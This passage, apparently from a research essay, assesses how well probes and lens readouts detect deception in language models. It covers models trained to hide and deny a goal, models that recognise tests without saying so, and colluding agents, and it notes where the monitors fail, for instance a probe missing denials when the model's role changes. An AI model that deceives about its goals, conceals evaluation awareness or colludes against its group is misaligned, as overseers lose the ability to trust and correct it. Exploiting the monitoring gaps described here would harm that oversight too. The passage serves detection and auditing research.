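| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a question on a hazardous topic | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

In the within-set results, hidden states a fifth of the way through the model already separate most of these lies from honest answers, and deeper layers do only slightly better.

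The transferred probe's results are less encouraging. In the last row, an AUC of 0.14 means that honest answers outscored lies 86 percent of the time, so an auditor who relied on it would mostly suspect the honest ones. Which depth works better also depends on the kind of lie, so an auditor who doesn't know in advance what a model might lie about could not use these results to choose a layer.

The within-set probe may not be detecting deception either. It is applied to activations at the end of a follow-up question that asks whether the last response was deceptive, where attention could already have brought in information about the response. If the lies in a test set are mostly denials and the honest answers mostly are not, the probe can separate them by their wording, which is easiest to decode in early layers. A classifier trained only on the words would show how much of the perfect score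 comes from wording. Without that control, the table shows that early layers can distinguish the two sets of answers, but not that they represent an intention to lie.

### The same words, true or false

Comparing identical statements that are lies in one case and honest in the other can rule out wording as the explanation for a probe's result. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Telling FIBS* with models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They asked each model about a goal it had and goals it didn't, so a denial could be either false or true. The probes had been trained mainly on 163,016 transcripts in which the text itself showed whether a statement was false.

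For five of the eight models, the AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997. The best result came from a model trained to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud company. On this model, the probe caught 94 percent of false denials at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 2 percent of honest ones. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally but still denied the goal, and the probe caught only 2 percent of these denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this role the model may, in a sense, not believe that it has the goal. A probe that finds nothing in one setting can therefore miss a goal that becomes active in another.

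These probes read six layers spread evenly from 30 to 90 percent of depth. Only the first is in the first third of the model, and the results don't show what it contributes. Running the same comparison separately at 10, 20 and 30 percent would be one of the best available tests of early detection, because a probe could not succeed by recognizing a denial.

A simpler baseline did just as well on the hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUC across the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their most flexible probe. Reading hidden states had a clearer advantage when they monitored AI agents for sabotage. In one set of tasks, the best probe's AUC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. With both set to flag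 1 percent of innocent steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a language model reading the transcript. So detectors with similar AUCs can differ greatly at the thresholds that matter in practice.

### Evaluation awareness that the model does not state

A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. When the UK AI Security Institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations in 45.5 percent of cases, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned unprompted that it was being tested in only 2.3 percent, down from 11.0 percent. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures as a reason to examine the model's internals.

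To create a known answer, researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol "§" in its response whenever it recognized a test, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from hidden states earlier in the text, using detectors that had never learned what it meant. The best results came from the position just before the model began to reason. Across four sets of prompts, the best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.661, the best of 22 J-lens scores had 0.717, and the best activation oracle setup had 0.632. Each figure is somewhat optimistic because it is the best of many versions.

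On one of the four sets, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone was a better predictor than the J-lens, with an AUC of 0.973 compared with 0.777. Detectors built on hidden states should always have to beat a baseline like this, especially in early layers.

Donnelly and colleagues used the J-lens only on layers 24 to 58 of 64, or about 38 to 91 percent of depth, because they took the workspace range from the work on Sonnet 4.5. The J-lens results therefore can't show whether early layers would have been better or worse. They also tried the oracle at 25, 50 and 75 percent of depth, and its best setup used 75 percent.

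Gurnee and colleagues had better results with a similar score on Opus 4.6. For each position, they took the average J-lens log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. Natural language autoencoders had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions for unspoken evaluation awareness, and the score separated flagged from unflagged positions with an AUC of 0.853. But the autoencoders are also imperfect, so the two methods could make the same mistakes.

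The AUC also overstates how useful the score would be for finding rare cases. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1 percent of the ordinary positions would catch about 20 percent of the positions in the other group, giving about 40 correct flags and 940 false ones. An auditor could still use the score to choose transcripts for closer reading, but a single flag would be weak evidence because most flags would be false.

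### Honest agents with suspicious readouts

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) shows why the same readout needs checking on innocent cases. The study used groups of four AI agents in which two had private instructions to work together against the group's task. Just before the agents replied, words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse appeared in the J-lens readouts of 86 of 100 colluders. They also appeared for 33 of 100 honest counterparts, the same agents with the same prompts but honest instructions.

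If 1 in 100 agents colluded, these rates would produce about 38 false alarms for every colluder found. Counting only words for remorse would cut this to about six, since they appeared for 51 colluders and only 3 honest agents. The colluders had also read instructions to deceive, so some of the words may just reflect their prompts.

Molinari and Bettineschi read these words only in layers 19 to 38 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which they identified as its workspace. Their main detector, which needs no labels, looks for concepts that two agents share but the rest of the group doesn't, and averages over every layer that has a lens. Across four models, it had an average AUC of 0.921 on the main test, compared with 0.993 for probes trained with labels. On a harder test, where agents had different roles, it scored 0.519, compared with 0.729 for the probes. Because the detector combines all these layers,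 its success doesn't show that the early ones help.

| Test | Depths read | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, sabotage by agents | Six layers, 30 to 90% | AUC 0.987 | 0.977 for the best monitor of actions |
| Donnelly and colleagues, unstated awareness, J-lens | About 38 to 91% | Median AUC 0.717 | 0.5 for guessing |
| Gurnee and colleagues, unstated awareness, J-lens | About 38 to 92% | AUC 0.853 | Labels from another reader |
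| Molinari and Bettineschi, suspicious words | Layers 19 to 38 | 86 of 100 colluders | 33 of 100 honest agents |
| Molinari and Bettineschi, shared concepts | Every layer with a lens | AUC 0.921 | 0.993 for labeled probes |

Three of these five tests leave out the early layers by design, and the other two combine layers in a way that hides what the early ones contribute. Their results therefore can't show whether deception is detectable in the first third of the layers.

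False alarms also add up over a long task. If a monitor flags 1 percent of innocent steps and an agent takes 50 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

This assumes the errors are independent. Errors in the same task probably occur together, which would lower the true figure, but an auditor would still have to review many innocent runs. Hollinsworth and colleagues say false positives could be an obstacle to using their probes in practice.

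### What an auditor can say about an early readout

The detection rate p and false-alarm rate f from the planted-concept test also determine how much a single readout should change an auditor's mind. Finding nothing changes the odds that the concept is present by a factor of

(1 − p) / (1 − f)

and finding it changes them by p / f. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10 percent suspicion that a model is representing a plan to deceive. With invented but plausible values for a good layer and a noisy one, and f = 0.05 for both, the suspicion would change as follows:

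| Layer | p | After an empty readout | After a matching word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 0.90 | 1.2% | 67% |
| Noisy | 0.06 | 9.9% | 12% |

An auditor learns little from either result at the noisy layer. Nobody has measured p for deceptive goals in the first third of a model. Until someone does, an auditor who finds nothing at those depths can report only that this lens found nothing there, not that the model had no such goal. A clean readout from the workspace layers is better evidence, but it doesn't rule out a practiced behavior.

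An alarming word in an early readout needs similar caution, because a long transcript offers many chances for a match. Suppose an auditor searches for the 28 tokens from the blackmail audit in the top 20 readouts at 5,000 positions in each of eight early layers. If each list were a random draw from a 100,000-token vocabulary, the auditor would expect about 220 matches. Real early lists are not random, and the same few junk tokens often recur, so "fake" could appear hundreds of times or never, and neither result would be informative.

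Such a word can still be a useful lead. The auditor can check whether the prompt contains or suggests it, whether it also appears when the model has honest instructions, and whether related words appear in the workspace layers at the same position. If the word passes these checks, the auditor can conclude that the early state probably contains related information. To conclude that the model was acting on that information, the auditor would also need a controlled ablation in the early layers alone.
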